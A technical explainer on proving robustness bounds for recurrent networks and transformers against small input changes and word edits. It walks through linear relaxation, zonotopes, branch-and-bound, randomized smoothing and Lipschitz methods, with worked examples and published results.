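Take a recurrent network that reads one number at each of two steps:

$$h_1 = \tanh(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \tanh(h_1 + x_2)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. With $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, $h_1$ is 0.462 and $h_2$ is $\tanh(0.662) = 0.580$. Suppose the network answers "yes" when $h_2$ is positive. The answer then flips when $h_1 + x_2$ falls to zero.

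If only step 2 moves, $x_2$ has to fall from 0.2 to −0.462, so the radius is 0.66. If only step 1 moves, $\tanh(x_1)$ has to fall to −0.2. That happens at $x_1 = -0.203$, which gives a radius of 0.70. If both steps move by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst choice lowers both, and the answer flips when

$$\tanh(0.5 - \varepsilon) + 0.2 - \varepsilon = 0$$

The solution is 0.35. The formula for linear models gives 0.34 from the two per-step radii, so this network is nearly linear over the relevant range.

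The exact answer was easy to compute because tanh can be inverted one step at a time. In a network with 64 hidden units per step, each unit depends on every unit in the previous step, and there is no such equation to solve.

### How POPQORN derives a bound

POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, replaces every curve in the network with straight lines. For a plain recurrent network with hidden state $h_t$ and activation function $\sigma$ (tanh, for instance), write

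$$y_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b, \qquad h_t = \sigma(y_t), \qquad f_k(X) = v_k \cdot h_T + d_k$$

The derivation has five stages.

1. **Find ranges.** For each hidden unit at each step, compute limits $l \le y \le u$ that hold for every allowed input. The method works forwards from the first step, treating each unit in turn as if it were the output of a shorter network.
2. **Draw two lines.** Over that range, enclose the activation between a lower and an upper line, $\alpha_L y + \beta_L \le \sigma(y) \le \alpha_U y + \beta_U$. This is the linear relaxation.
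3. **Substitute backwards.** To bound the score $f_k$ from above, start at the output and replace each unit of $h_T$ with a line. A unit with a positive weight gets its upper line, and a unit with a negative weight gets its lower line. The score is now bounded by a linear function of $y_T$, which is itself a linear function of $x_T$ and $h_{T-1}$. Set the $x_T$ part aside and treat $h_{T-1}$ in the same way. After $T$ rounds only inputs and constants remain:

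$$f_k(X') \le C_k + \sum_t A_{k,t} \cdot x'_t$$

4. **Apply Hölder's inequality.** The bound is now a linear model, so the formula from the first section applies. A change of size $\varepsilon$ to step $t$ can add at most $\varepsilon \|A_{k,t}\|_q$, and the highest possible score is

$$U_k(\varepsilon) = C_k + \sum_t A_{k,t} \cdot x_t + \varepsilon \sum_t \|A_{k,t}\|_q$$

5. **Compare and bisect.** The same steps with the lines swapped give a lowest possible score $L_c(\varepsilon)$ for the current answer $c$. If $L_c(\varepsilon)$ is greater than $U_k(\varepsilon)$ for every rival $k$, the radius $\varepsilon$ is certified.

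The lines depend on $\varepsilon$, because a larger $\varepsilon$ widens the ranges and pushes the lines apart. A single division therefore cannot give the radius, as it would in a linear model. Instead, POPQORN tries a value of $\varepsilon$, raises it if the proof succeeds, lowers it if the proof fails, and stops when the largest value that succeeded and the smallest that failed are close enough.

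For a per-step bound, only step $s$ may move, so only one of the norms carries the radius:

$$U_k(\varepsilon) = C_k + \sum_t A_{k,t} \cdot x_t + \varepsilon \|A_{k,s}\|_q$$

The other inputs still contribute to the score through the first sum, but their values are fixed. The calculation has to be repeated for each step, so a profile of a 30-step sequence takes 30 bisections.

Here is the method on the two-step network, with both steps allowed to move by 0.3. The sign of $h_2$ is the sign of $h_1 + x_2$, so a lower bound on that sum is enough. The first input lies between 0.2 and 0.8, where tanh bends downwards, so the straight line joining the ends of the curve lies below it:

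$$h_1 \ge 0.778\,x_1 + 0.042$$

Substituting gives $h_1 + x_2 \ge 0.778\,x_1 + x_2 + 0.042$, and the right-hand side is 0.631 at the original input. Changing both steps by up to 0.3 each can lower it by at most $0.3 \times (0.778 + 1) = 0.533$. That leaves at least 0.098, which certifies a radius of 0.3. Bisection then fails at 0.4, fails very narrowly at 0.35, succeeds at 0.325 and converges to 0.349, the true radius. It also recovers both per-step radii exactly.

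When only step $s$ changes, the hidden states before $s$ are constants and need no bounding lines. The change then passes through $T - s + 1$ layers of relaxation, from one for the last step to $T$ for the first. Certificates for early steps are therefore probably looser, which can make the start of a sequence look more fragile than it is. This may partly explain Ko and colleagues' observation that later pen strokes tend to have larger bounds.

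### Where the bounds become loose

The two-step network loses nothing because each input enters the calculation once. In a larger network, the same input reaches the output by many routes, and some of its effects cancel. Consider a network with two hidden units that both compute $\tanh(x)$, and an output that adds one and subtracts the other:

$$0.3 + \tanh(x) - \tanh(x)$$

The output is always 0.3, so no change to $x$ can flip its sign and the true radius is infinite. A proof around $x = 0$ that uses only the range of each unit gives a finite radius. If $x$ moves by up to $\varepsilon$, each unit lies between $-\tanh\varepsilon$ and $\tanh\varepsilon$. The worst combination gives $0.3 - 2\tanh\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $\varepsilon \approx 0.15$. This calculation assumes that $x$ can be at the bottom of its range for the first unit and at the top for the second at the same time.

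Linear relaxation recovers part of the loss because the lines keep track of $x$. Suppose both lines have slope $a$, so that $\tanh(x)$ lies between $ax - e$ and $ax + e$. The output is then at least

$$0.3 + (ax - e) - (ax + e) = 0.3 - 2e$$

The two $ax$ terms cancel, leaving only the gap between the lines. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a slope of 0.816 gives $e = 0.055$, so the output is at least 0.19 and the proof succeeds easily. With the tightest pair of parallel lines, the proof succeeds up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.66, eleven times the interval result.

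The choice of lines greatly affects the certified value. DeepZ, an older method, uses the slope of the curve at whichever end of the range is flatter, and certifies 0.68 for this network. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) takes the line joining the two ends, slides it up and down until it just touches the curve, and certifies 1.34.

The cancellation also depends on bounding the difference between the scores directly. If two rival classes have scores $0.3 + \tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(x)$, bounding each score separately and comparing the worst cases brings the certified radius back to 0.15. POPQORN's published test compares separate bounds. Several later verifiers bound the difference directly.

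### Planes for LSTM gates

An LSTM is harder to enclose because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. It carries a second internal vector, the cell state $c_t$, and uses gates with values between 0 and 1 to control what it keeps, adds and passes on:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, $g_t$ is the new candidate content, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Each gate is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like tanh but running from 0 to 1. The verifier therefore has to enclose surfaces such as $\sigma(v)\,z$ and $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid, between planes instead of lines.

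Flat planes at the highest and lowest points of the surface always enclose it, but they don't capture how it varies with $v$ and $z$. If both variables lie between −1 and 1, the product $\sigma(v)\,z$ ranges from −0.731 to 0.731, so the flat planes are 1.46 apart. The tilted planes $0.5z - 0.231$ and $0.5z + 0.231$ also enclose the surface but are 0.46 apart.

Ko and colleagues find tilted planes by gradient descent, which is slow because it means solving a small optimisation problem for each product. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the best lower plane for $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ has no closed formula, because finding a single plane involves six unknowns and the surface is neither convex nor concave.

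### The first experiment

Ko and colleagues first tested POPQORN on twelve plain recurrent networks and LSTMs that classify images of handwritten digits, reading each image in 4, 7 or 14 steps. They allowed the input to change at every step at once. They compared the certified radius with the CLEVER-RNN estimate and with the smallest successful change found by an attack, which is an upper bound on the true minimum.

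CLEVER-RNN uses the steepness of the margin. Let $L_t$ be the largest gradient norm of the margin with respect to step $t$, anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon_0$ of the input. The estimate is

$$\min\left\{ \frac{g(X)}{\sum_t L_t},\ \varepsilon_0 \right\}$$

This radius has the same form as the exact radius of a linear model. It would be a true lower bound if the $L_t$ were exact, since the margin can't fall faster than its steepest slope. But CLEVER-RNN estimates the $L_t$ and can underestimate the steepest slope, which makes the radius too large. Keeping only one $L_t$ in the sum would give a per-step version.

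These are the average $\ell_2$ radii for plain recurrent networks with 64 hidden units.

| Steps | Certified | CLEVER-RNN | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.249 | 1.201 | 1.707 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.111 | 0.812 | 1.145 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 0.053 | 0.686 | 0.928 | 17.6 |

At 14 steps, the true average could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the certified and attack columns. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the ratio between the two columns also grows, from 5.7 at 4 steps to 15.3 at 14 steps.

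Most of the widening probably comes from the proof method. Cutting an image into more steps gives each step fewer pixels, so it is fairer to compare the overall change to the image, which can reach $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon$ for $T$ steps. On that scale, going from 4 steps to 14 barely changes the attack's figure, from 3.4 to 3.5, but lowers the certified figure from 0.50 to 0.20. The images stay about equally hard to attack, while relaxation errors in the proof build up with each step. The networks were trained separately, so differences between them could also explain some of the widening.

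CLEVER-RNN's estimate usually falls between the other two values, but it can overstate the robustness. In the $\ell_1$ norm at 14 steps, its average for the 64-unit network is 2.60, while the attack's is 2.11. The attack gives an upper bound on the true value, so CLEVER-RNN's estimate must be too high for at least some inputs.

Computing the LSTM certificates took about four hours per 1,000 inputs at 4 steps, and a day at 14 steps, on a server with 16 Tesla K80 graphics processors. The other experiments together took about ten hours on one processor.

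### Cert-RNN

Du and colleagues designed Cert-RNN to give tighter bounds with less computation. It represents each quantity in the network as a zonotope, which is a central value plus a weighted sum of noise terms that each lie between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same input share noise terms, so effects that cancel in the network also cancel in the proof. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights lose no precision. Each curve adds one new noise term to cover the gap between its bounding lines.

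For LSTM gates, Du and colleagues replaced the gradient search with ready-made formulas, which have nine cases for a sigmoid times a tanh and three for a sigmoid times a plain variable. To measure one-step robustness for each input, they found each step's radius separately by bisection and kept the smallest. The table gives the average results in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for networks with 32 hidden units. All but the last row are for handwritten digits.

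| Network | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2 steps | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Plain, 14 steps | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.44 | 13.44 |
| LSTM, 1 step | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM, 4 steps | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM, 7 steps | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |
| Plain, film reviews | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 1,342.20 | 40.20 |

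Cert-RNN's advantage over POPQORN depends on the type of network. On plain networks its certificates are clearly larger, though on the digits it took longer, partly because only POPQORN ran in parallel. On the longer LSTMs the certificates are almost the same, but Cert-RNN runs about 17 to 19 times faster. For an LSTM on film reviews, POPQORN needed more than 24 hours for a single word, while Cert-RNN completed its evaluation in about 41 hours.

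Du and colleagues attribute POPQORN's smaller radii to interval arithmetic that ignores how variables are related. This is only partly fair, because POPQORN's backward substitution expresses each score as a function of the inputs and so keeps some of those relations. They also wrongly treat POPQORN as limited to one-step changes, as Zhang and colleagues do.

When Du and colleagues allowed every step to change, the average certificate for the 14-step plain network fell from 0.0270 for one step to 0.0127. If all 14 steps mattered equally in a linear model, it would have fallen to a fourteenth of its one-step value. So a few steps seem to account for most of the fragility, at least as measured by the certificates. The figures for this test need some care, because for one seven-step network the reported all-step bound, 0.0044, is larger than the one-step bound, 0.0037. An all-step certificate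 shouldn't exceed a one-step certificate, so either at least one of those numbers is wrong or the two come from different inputs.

A smaller certificate doesn't necessarily mean a less robust network. Du and colleagues conclude from their bounds that LSTMs with fewer steps and fewer hidden units are more robust. But more steps also mean more relaxation error, which they suggest is why LSTMs get smaller certificates than plain networks. Ko and colleagues found the opposite for hidden units. In their digit experiment, certificates and attack distances both generally grew with the number of units. If the certificate shrinks but the attack distance doesn't, the proof method is more likely the cause than the network.

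### Better planes

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, chooses its planes by linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It samples points on the surface and finds the plane that lies below all of them and as close to them as possible. The surface may still dip below the plane between the sampled points, which would invalidate the proof, so Prover calculates the deepest dip exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.

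The tightest plane for each product isn't always the best choice for the whole network. Ryou and colleagues show this with a single LSTM cell whose input can lie anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2. With the tightest individual planes, the lower bound on the margin is −0.11, so the proof fails. Prover then computes five candidate planes for each surface and adjusts their mixture by gradient descent, which raises the bound to 0.01 and lets the proof succeed. The largest network they verified was an LSTM with four stacked layers of 256 units each, trained on motion-sensor data.

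Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the upper and lower planes together to make the solid between them as small and compact as they can. They tested their verifier, DeepPrism, on LSTMs that read handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.012. With one pair of planes per product, it certified 83% of inputs for a four-step network, compared with 45% for Prover and 40% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. For a seven-step network, the figures were 53%, 14% and 7%. DeepPrism's lead over Prover nearly disappears when both verifiers mix several planes, so the choice of a single plane matters most when there is no time to mix several.

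On film reviews, DeepPrism certified 84% of inputs and Prover 77% when the embeddings could change by up to 0.05. At 0.15, DeepPrism certified 2% and Prover 0%.

Better lines and planes can improve the certified radius only up to a limit. The survey *SoK* (2020) reports that even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact method. That figure comes from networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

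### Splitting the problem

Another method divides a difficult range in two and proves each part separately. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The function has a corner at zero, so the usual pair of parallel lines bounding it leaves a gap of 0.028. Splitting the range at zero removes this unit's error, because the output is exactly zero below that point and equals the input above it. If the proof succeeds in both cases, it holds for the whole range. However, each unit split can double the number of cases.

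Lin and Hong (2026) apply this to recurrent networks in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. They start with POPQORN's bounds and, if the proof fails, look for units whose range crosses zero. They rank these units by an estimate of their influence on the output, keep the top five and split the earliest first, because an error at an early step passes through all the later ones. Tanh and sigmoid have no corner at zero, so in their LSTM tests they choose the split point that minimizes the total area between the bounding lines.

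They used 50 inputs per network and allowed every step to change. For each input, they raised the radius in increments of 0.001 until the ordinary proof failed, then checked whether splitting made the proof succeed at that radius. On pen-stroke sequences of 30 steps, splitting succeeded for 30 of 50 inputs on a tanh network with 16 hidden units, but for only 3 of 50 on one with 128. At 45 steps, the counts were 16 and 1. Each success shows only that the certified radius grew by at least one increment, so the counts don't measure how much of the gap to the true radius splitting closes.

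The longest sequences in these tests had 45 steps, and the widest plain networks had 128 units. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong stopped at 7 steps and 32 units, where splitting made the proof succeed for 8 to 15 of 50 inputs. Each extra LSTM step adds four gate relaxations, so one split removes a smaller share of the total error.

General-purpose verifiers now cover LSTMs too. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended splitting to almost any function, including the products in LSTM gates. The method calculates good split points once per network and stores them in a table, which saves time when checking many inputs. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's international competition in 2023 and 2024.

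Most of these later results allow every step to change, but the same verifiers can certify a single step by allowing no change at the others. Recurrent networks that control a machine or a game character are harder to verify, because each action affects what the network reads next. One approach converts the network into a finite set of states and checks those, but *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which limits the approach to small networks.

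## Proving it for transformers and for whole-word edits

A recurrent network passes a change along from one step to the next. In a transformer, a change to one word reaches every position within a single layer, through self-attention. Each position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and then takes a weighted average of all the values:

$$S_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{S_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

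The score $S_{ij}$ determines how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The formula omits a constant scaling factor.

Self-attention is harder to bound than a layer of tanh units because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and a change to the input can affect both factors. The difficulty grows sharply after the first layer. If one word of a 20-word sentence changes, 39 of the first layer's 400 attention scores involve that word, and only its score with itself multiplies two uncertain vectors. But every output of that layer depends on the changed word, so all 400 scores in the second layer multiply two uncertain vectors.

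### Bounding a product

Shi and colleagues enclose each product between two planes. Let $x$ lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives a lower plane, and doing the same with $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ gives an upper one:

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

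Shi and colleagues proved that no other planes have a smaller average gap to the product. The formulas also replace the slow gradient search that POPQORN uses for LSTM gates.

The product $xy$ exceeds its lower bound by exactly $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$. This gap is zero if either factor is fixed, so the first layer loses little precision when only one word changes. If both factors vary, the average gap is a quarter of the product of the widths of their ranges. Doubling both widths quadruples the average gap, and the wider ranges carry into the next layer.

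For the softmax, the method bounds each exponential between two lines, adds these bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal. The lower line for the exponential must stay above zero. Otherwise the range for the sum could include zero, and its reciprocal would be unbounded.

### Working forwards and backwards

In a transformer, POPQORN's backward substitution would need a separate coefficient matrix for each pair of output and earlier positions. With $m$ sub-layers and $n$ words, the number of matrices grows as $m^2n^2$.

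Shi and colleagues avoid most of these matrices by working forwards through self-attention. They bound each query, key and value by linear functions of the changed word's embedding, and carry those functions through the scores, the softmax and the weighted average. The rest of the network processes each position separately, so there they substitute backwards to the nearest attention layer, then use its forward functions to express the bounds in terms of the input. This reduces the number of matrices by a factor of $n$, so it grows as $m^2n$. Unchanged words are constants, so the forward functions need coefficients only for words that may change. The method therefore takes the least computation for a single word.

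The method doesn't work forwards everywhere because that gives looser bounds. A forward pass multiplies the gap between the bounds by the absolute values of the weights, so the bounds don't account for effects that cancel in the network. In a test with small networks on SST, forward bounds alone certified an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.366 in 12.6 seconds. Backward bounds alone certified 0.439 in 178.8 seconds, and combining the two certified the same radius in 24.3 seconds.

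### What the bounds certify

For the main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on Yelp and SST. The networks had one to three layers, four attention heads and 256 hidden units per position. For each network, they took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words and computed a radius at every position. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ radii. The upper bound is the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction, and the last column gives the radii certified using simple interval arithmetic.

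| | Layers | Upper bound | Certified | Certified ÷ upper | Intervals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | 0.00031 |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | 0.00000022 |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | 0.00000000071 |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% | 0.00027 |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% | 0.00000038 |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 29% | 0.00000000067 |

The certified radius on Yelp falls by 85% when the network has three layers instead of one, but the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction hardly changes. Most of the fall probably comes from looser bounds rather than from deeper networks being more fragile.

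Even a perfect verifier wouldn't reach 100% in this table, because the smallest change to a word's vector that flips the prediction may produce a vector that matches no actual word. This probably also explains why the one-layer Yelp certificate is only 13% of the upper bound in the $\ell_1$ norm. Replacing a word usually changes most entries of its vector, while the most damaging change of a given $\ell_1$ size can be concentrated in one entry.

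Shi and colleagues left out BERT and other large pre-trained models because they considered them too hard to bound tightly with the methods of the time. They also had to simplify their own networks by removing the division from layer normalization. This step normally subtracts the mean of the entries in each position's vector and divides by their standard deviation, which is computed from the squares of the entries' deviations from the mean. When the range of a deviation crosses zero, the lower bound for its square is zero, so the verifier may have to allow for division by a very small number.

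Removing the division from normalization barely changed accuracy but greatly strengthened the certificates. With standard normalization, the one-layer Yelp network reached 91.7% accuracy, but its average certificate was only 0.13% of the upper bound. Without the division, accuracy was 91.5% and the average certificate was 48% of the upper bound. The percentages in the table therefore apply to transformers designed to be easier to verify, and ordinary transformers of the same size would have far lower percentages.

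### Exact radii for a small transformer

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) computes exact radii by replacing the network's softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax weights also add up to 1, but the function is made up of linear pieces. For two scores of 0.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38, while sparsemax gives 0.75 and 0.25. When the scores differ by 1 or more, sparsemax gives all the weight to the higher one.

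A network built from piecewise-linear functions and products can be written as an optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables indicating which linear piece applies. A general-purpose solver then searches for the smallest input change that flips the network's answer and proves that no smaller one exists.

Their network uses ten time steps of 14 measurements each to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. It has one layer and about 1,600 neurons. Only the last time step may change, so the result is exactly the per-step radius at that position. Even this problem had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

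Two techniques made the problem faster to solve. The first uses the fact that a position's weight is lowest when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible, which gives much tighter ranges for the weights. Liao and colleagues also searched outwards in stages, first for flips within 0.01 of the input, then between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. On five test inputs, the average time fell from 2,367 seconds to 223 seconds. The slower average includes some runs that hit a one-hour limit.

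They then compared the transformer with a similar-sized network that has no attention. The transformer was more accurate (98.3% against 97.5%), but its radius was smaller on 32 of 60 inputs and larger on 26. They also trained five networks of each type and tested 20 inputs on each. All 100 radii for the networks without attention were at least 0.01 in $\ell_1$, compared with 69 of 100 for the transformers. These radii are exact, so loose bounds can't explain the difference. The difference may not hold for the other nine time steps or for language.

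### Verifiers since 2021

In most later work, researchers keep softmax and try to bound it, or the products around it, more tightly. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended the zonotopes that Cert-RNN uses for recurrent networks. They reported average radii 28 times as large as the previous best.

Later papers disagree about how this verifier, DeepT, compares with Shi and colleagues' method. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as more precise but slower, while *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as faster but no more precise. The two groups may have different versions of Shi and colleagues' method in mind. Zhang, Shen and colleagues compare DeepT with the combined forward and backward pass, while Huang and colleagues describe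 a method that substitutes backwards all the way to the input, which is slower and can give tighter bounds.

DeepT does better than the combined pass in Zhang, Shen and colleagues' own measurements, and its advantage grows in deeper networks. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ radii for one word and the seconds needed per word for Yelp networks with 128 hidden units per position.

| Layers | Shi and colleagues | DeepT | Seconds, Shi and colleagues | Seconds, DeepT |
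|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 5.6 | 24.1 |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.088 | 26.8 | 48.4 |
| 12 | not reported | 0.025 | not reported | 112.4 |

GaLileo itself bounds the softmax as a single function of all the scores. Handling the exponentials, sum and reciprocal separately loses the fact that the same score appears above and below the fraction line. Suppose two scores each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Combining the separate ranges puts the first weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. The true range is 0.27 to 0.73. (Linear bounds keep some of the connection and lose less.)

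Zhang, Shen and colleagues report radii up to 2.9 times those of Shi and colleagues' method in their main comparison. But their published formula for the softmax can give a lower bound that is too high. Suppose the first of two scores lies between 0 and 1, and the second between −1 and 0. The first weight is lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. The formula's lower bound starts at that value and rises by 0.231 as the first score increases to 1 and by another 0.231 as the second falls to −1. This gives a lower bound of 0.962 at a point where the true weight is 0.881.

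The formula is wrong because it measures the effect of each score with the other at its least favourable value. As the weight approaches 1, the curve flattens, so the second score adds less than it would have alone. Unless the GaLileo program differs from the published formula, its radii are not certificates. The table's figures for the two older methods don't depend on the formula.

Huang and colleagues concentrate on the products. Besides the lower plane given above, there is another that starts from the opposite corner of the range, and any mixture of the two has the same average gap. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, the planes are $-x - y - 1$ and $x + y - 1$. At $x = y = 1$, where the product is 1, the first plane gives −3 and the second gives 1. At $x = y = -1$, the product is still 1 but the planes' values are swapped. The better plane therefore depends on where the most damaging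 input lies, which is unknown in advance. Huang and colleagues tune the mixture by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the final margin.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 60 sentence-position pairs from Yelp and 50 from SST, again with one to three layers. The average $\ell_2$ radius grew consistently but only slightly, by 0.5% to 9%, with the largest gains in three-layer networks. Checking one radius in a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for fixed planes, and each certificate needed about 15 checks. Like Shi and colleagues six years earlier, they didn't test larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of current verification techniques and of their hardware.

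The largest transformer with a complete proof of robustness to changes in one word's vector appears to be a 12-layer network that Zhang, Shen and colleagues checked with Shi and colleagues' method. It has 512 hidden units per position and about 14 million weights excluding embeddings, compared with about 85 million in the standard BERT. Its average certified $\ell_2$ radius on SST was 0.009. If the words that would flip its prediction are about as far from the original word as in Shi and colleagues' three-layer SST network, this radius is less than 2% of that distance.

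*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to two pre-trained models, BERT-tiny (two layers, 4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters). The GPT-2 check is not a complete proof because it relies on an estimate of how far the model's final internal vector can move to rule out most of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The estimate comes from 20 sampled changes, with a safety factor of two, so an untried change could move the vector further than estimated.

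### From vectors to edits

A certified radius of 0.009 may well be too small to contain any other word's vector, in which case the certificate covers no edit that a person could type. A guarantee about edits covers the replacement words themselves, however far apart their vectors are.

For one-word replacements, exhaustive search already amounts to a proof, because if no replacement flips the answer, the certified radius is at least one edit. The search also produces a profile, since it records the positions where a replacement flips the answer.

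Most of the faster methods return a single number for the sentence. A certified radius of one edit means that no permitted edit at any one position changes the answer. This gives a lower bound on robustness at every position but doesn't rank the positions, and if the certificate fails, it doesn't show which word is responsible.

### Boxes around synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues take each word in a text and draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of that word and its permitted synonyms. They then pass the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic. If the current answer still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of these synonyms can change it.

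This guarantee is stronger than a radius of one edit because it allows every word to change at once. The proof can fail on a robust text because each box also contains points that aren't words. To get a profile, a verifier could draw a box at one position, keep the other words fixed, and repeat the proof for each position.

The method depends on short synonym lists. If any word could replace any other, each box would have to contain the entire vocabulary, and the proof would have to cover all texts of that length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that this would make verification impossible.

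DeepT extends synonym certificates to transformers. Bonaert and colleagues used it to certify long sentences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. They estimate that trying all the combinations would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certifying them.

### Voting over altered copies

Another group of methods doesn't use the network's internals. They make many randomly altered copies of a text, run the classifier on each, and take the most common answer. One edit affects only some of the copies, which limits how many answers it can change.

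SAFER makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. Suppose a word has ten possible replacements, and an attacker swaps in a synonym that shares eight of them. The random draws before and after the attack then overlap by 80%, so the edit can lower the winning answer's share of the vote by at most 20 percentage points. With two classes, that substitution cannot change an answer that has more than 70% of the vote. A guarantee against any single edit has to assume that the attacker changes the word with the least overlap.

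Masking removes the need for synonym lists, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues note of a method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023. Each copy shows $k$ of the $n$ words and hides the rest. A changed word can affect only the copies that show it, so one edit can shift at most $k/n$ of the votes. For $d$ changed words, the limit is

$$1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If each copy shows 6 words out of 30, one edit can shift at most 20% of the votes and two edits at most 37%. With two classes, the winning answer needs more than 70% of the vote for a certified radius of one edit, and more than 87% for two. Showing fewer words lowers these thresholds but gives the classifier less text to use.

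A certificate for one edit covers replacing a word with any other, even an antonym that ought to change the answer. The limit of $k/n$ is the same at every position, so it doesn't show which words matter, but the copies give some indication. Changing word $t$ can remove votes for the current answer only from copies that show word $t$, so counting those votes separately for each word would give a rough profile.

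Masking keeps the text the same length, so it covers only replacements. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes words at random, which also covers edits that change the length. Suppose each copy drops every word with a probability of 90%, and the current answer gets 95% of the vote. If an attacker inserts a word, 90% of the new copies drop it and are equivalent to copies of the original text, so the answer keeps at least $0.9 \times 0.95$, or 85.5%, of the vote. If the attacker replaces a word, only votes from the 10% of copies that keep the new word can change, so the answer keeps at least $95\% - 10\%$, or 85%.

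Since these methods need only the classifier's answers, they work with models of any size. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not the underlying model, so getting its protection requires running the model many times for each answer. The guarantee is also statistical, because there are 593,775 ways to show 6 words out of 30, and in practice a program samples some of them and estimates the share of the vote with a chosen level of confidence.

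### A limit on the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give certificates for single characters without sampling. They measure changes by Levenshtein distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. If each edit can reduce the margin by at most $G$, the certified radius is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{margin}}{G} \right\rfloor$$

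where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.3 and a $G$ of 1, no two edits can flip the answer. The number $G$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Finding the radius takes one run of the network.

To find $G$, they multiply the limits for the individual layers. Levenshtein distance can't compare the vectors inside a network, so between layers they use a related measure in which replacing one vector with another counts as the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector counts as its length. The limit for the embedding is the largest change, by this measure, that a single-character edit can cause. In a convolutional layer, which slides a window along the text, one character falls within several windows, so the limit is the sum of the character's effects at each possible position in the window.

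Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large to be useful. On SST-2, a network trained without restriction was 87.2% accurate, but its $G$ was 129 and the method certified no sentences. Dividing each layer by its own limit during training keeps $G$ at 1 or below. The method then certified 7.2% of sentences, but accuracy fell to 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

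The table compares the certificates with exhaustive search and interval arithmetic for networks trained with this restriction. Each column gives a share of texts, and the last gives the share still answered correctly after a search for two edits that would flip the answer.

| | One edit: exact | One edit: intervals | One edit: Lipschitz | Two edits: Lipschitz | Two edits: survived search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
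| AG News | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 46.47% |
| SST-2 | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 0.73% | 30.70% |
| IMDB | 46.73% | 37.57% | 8.67% | 0.87% | 35.10% |
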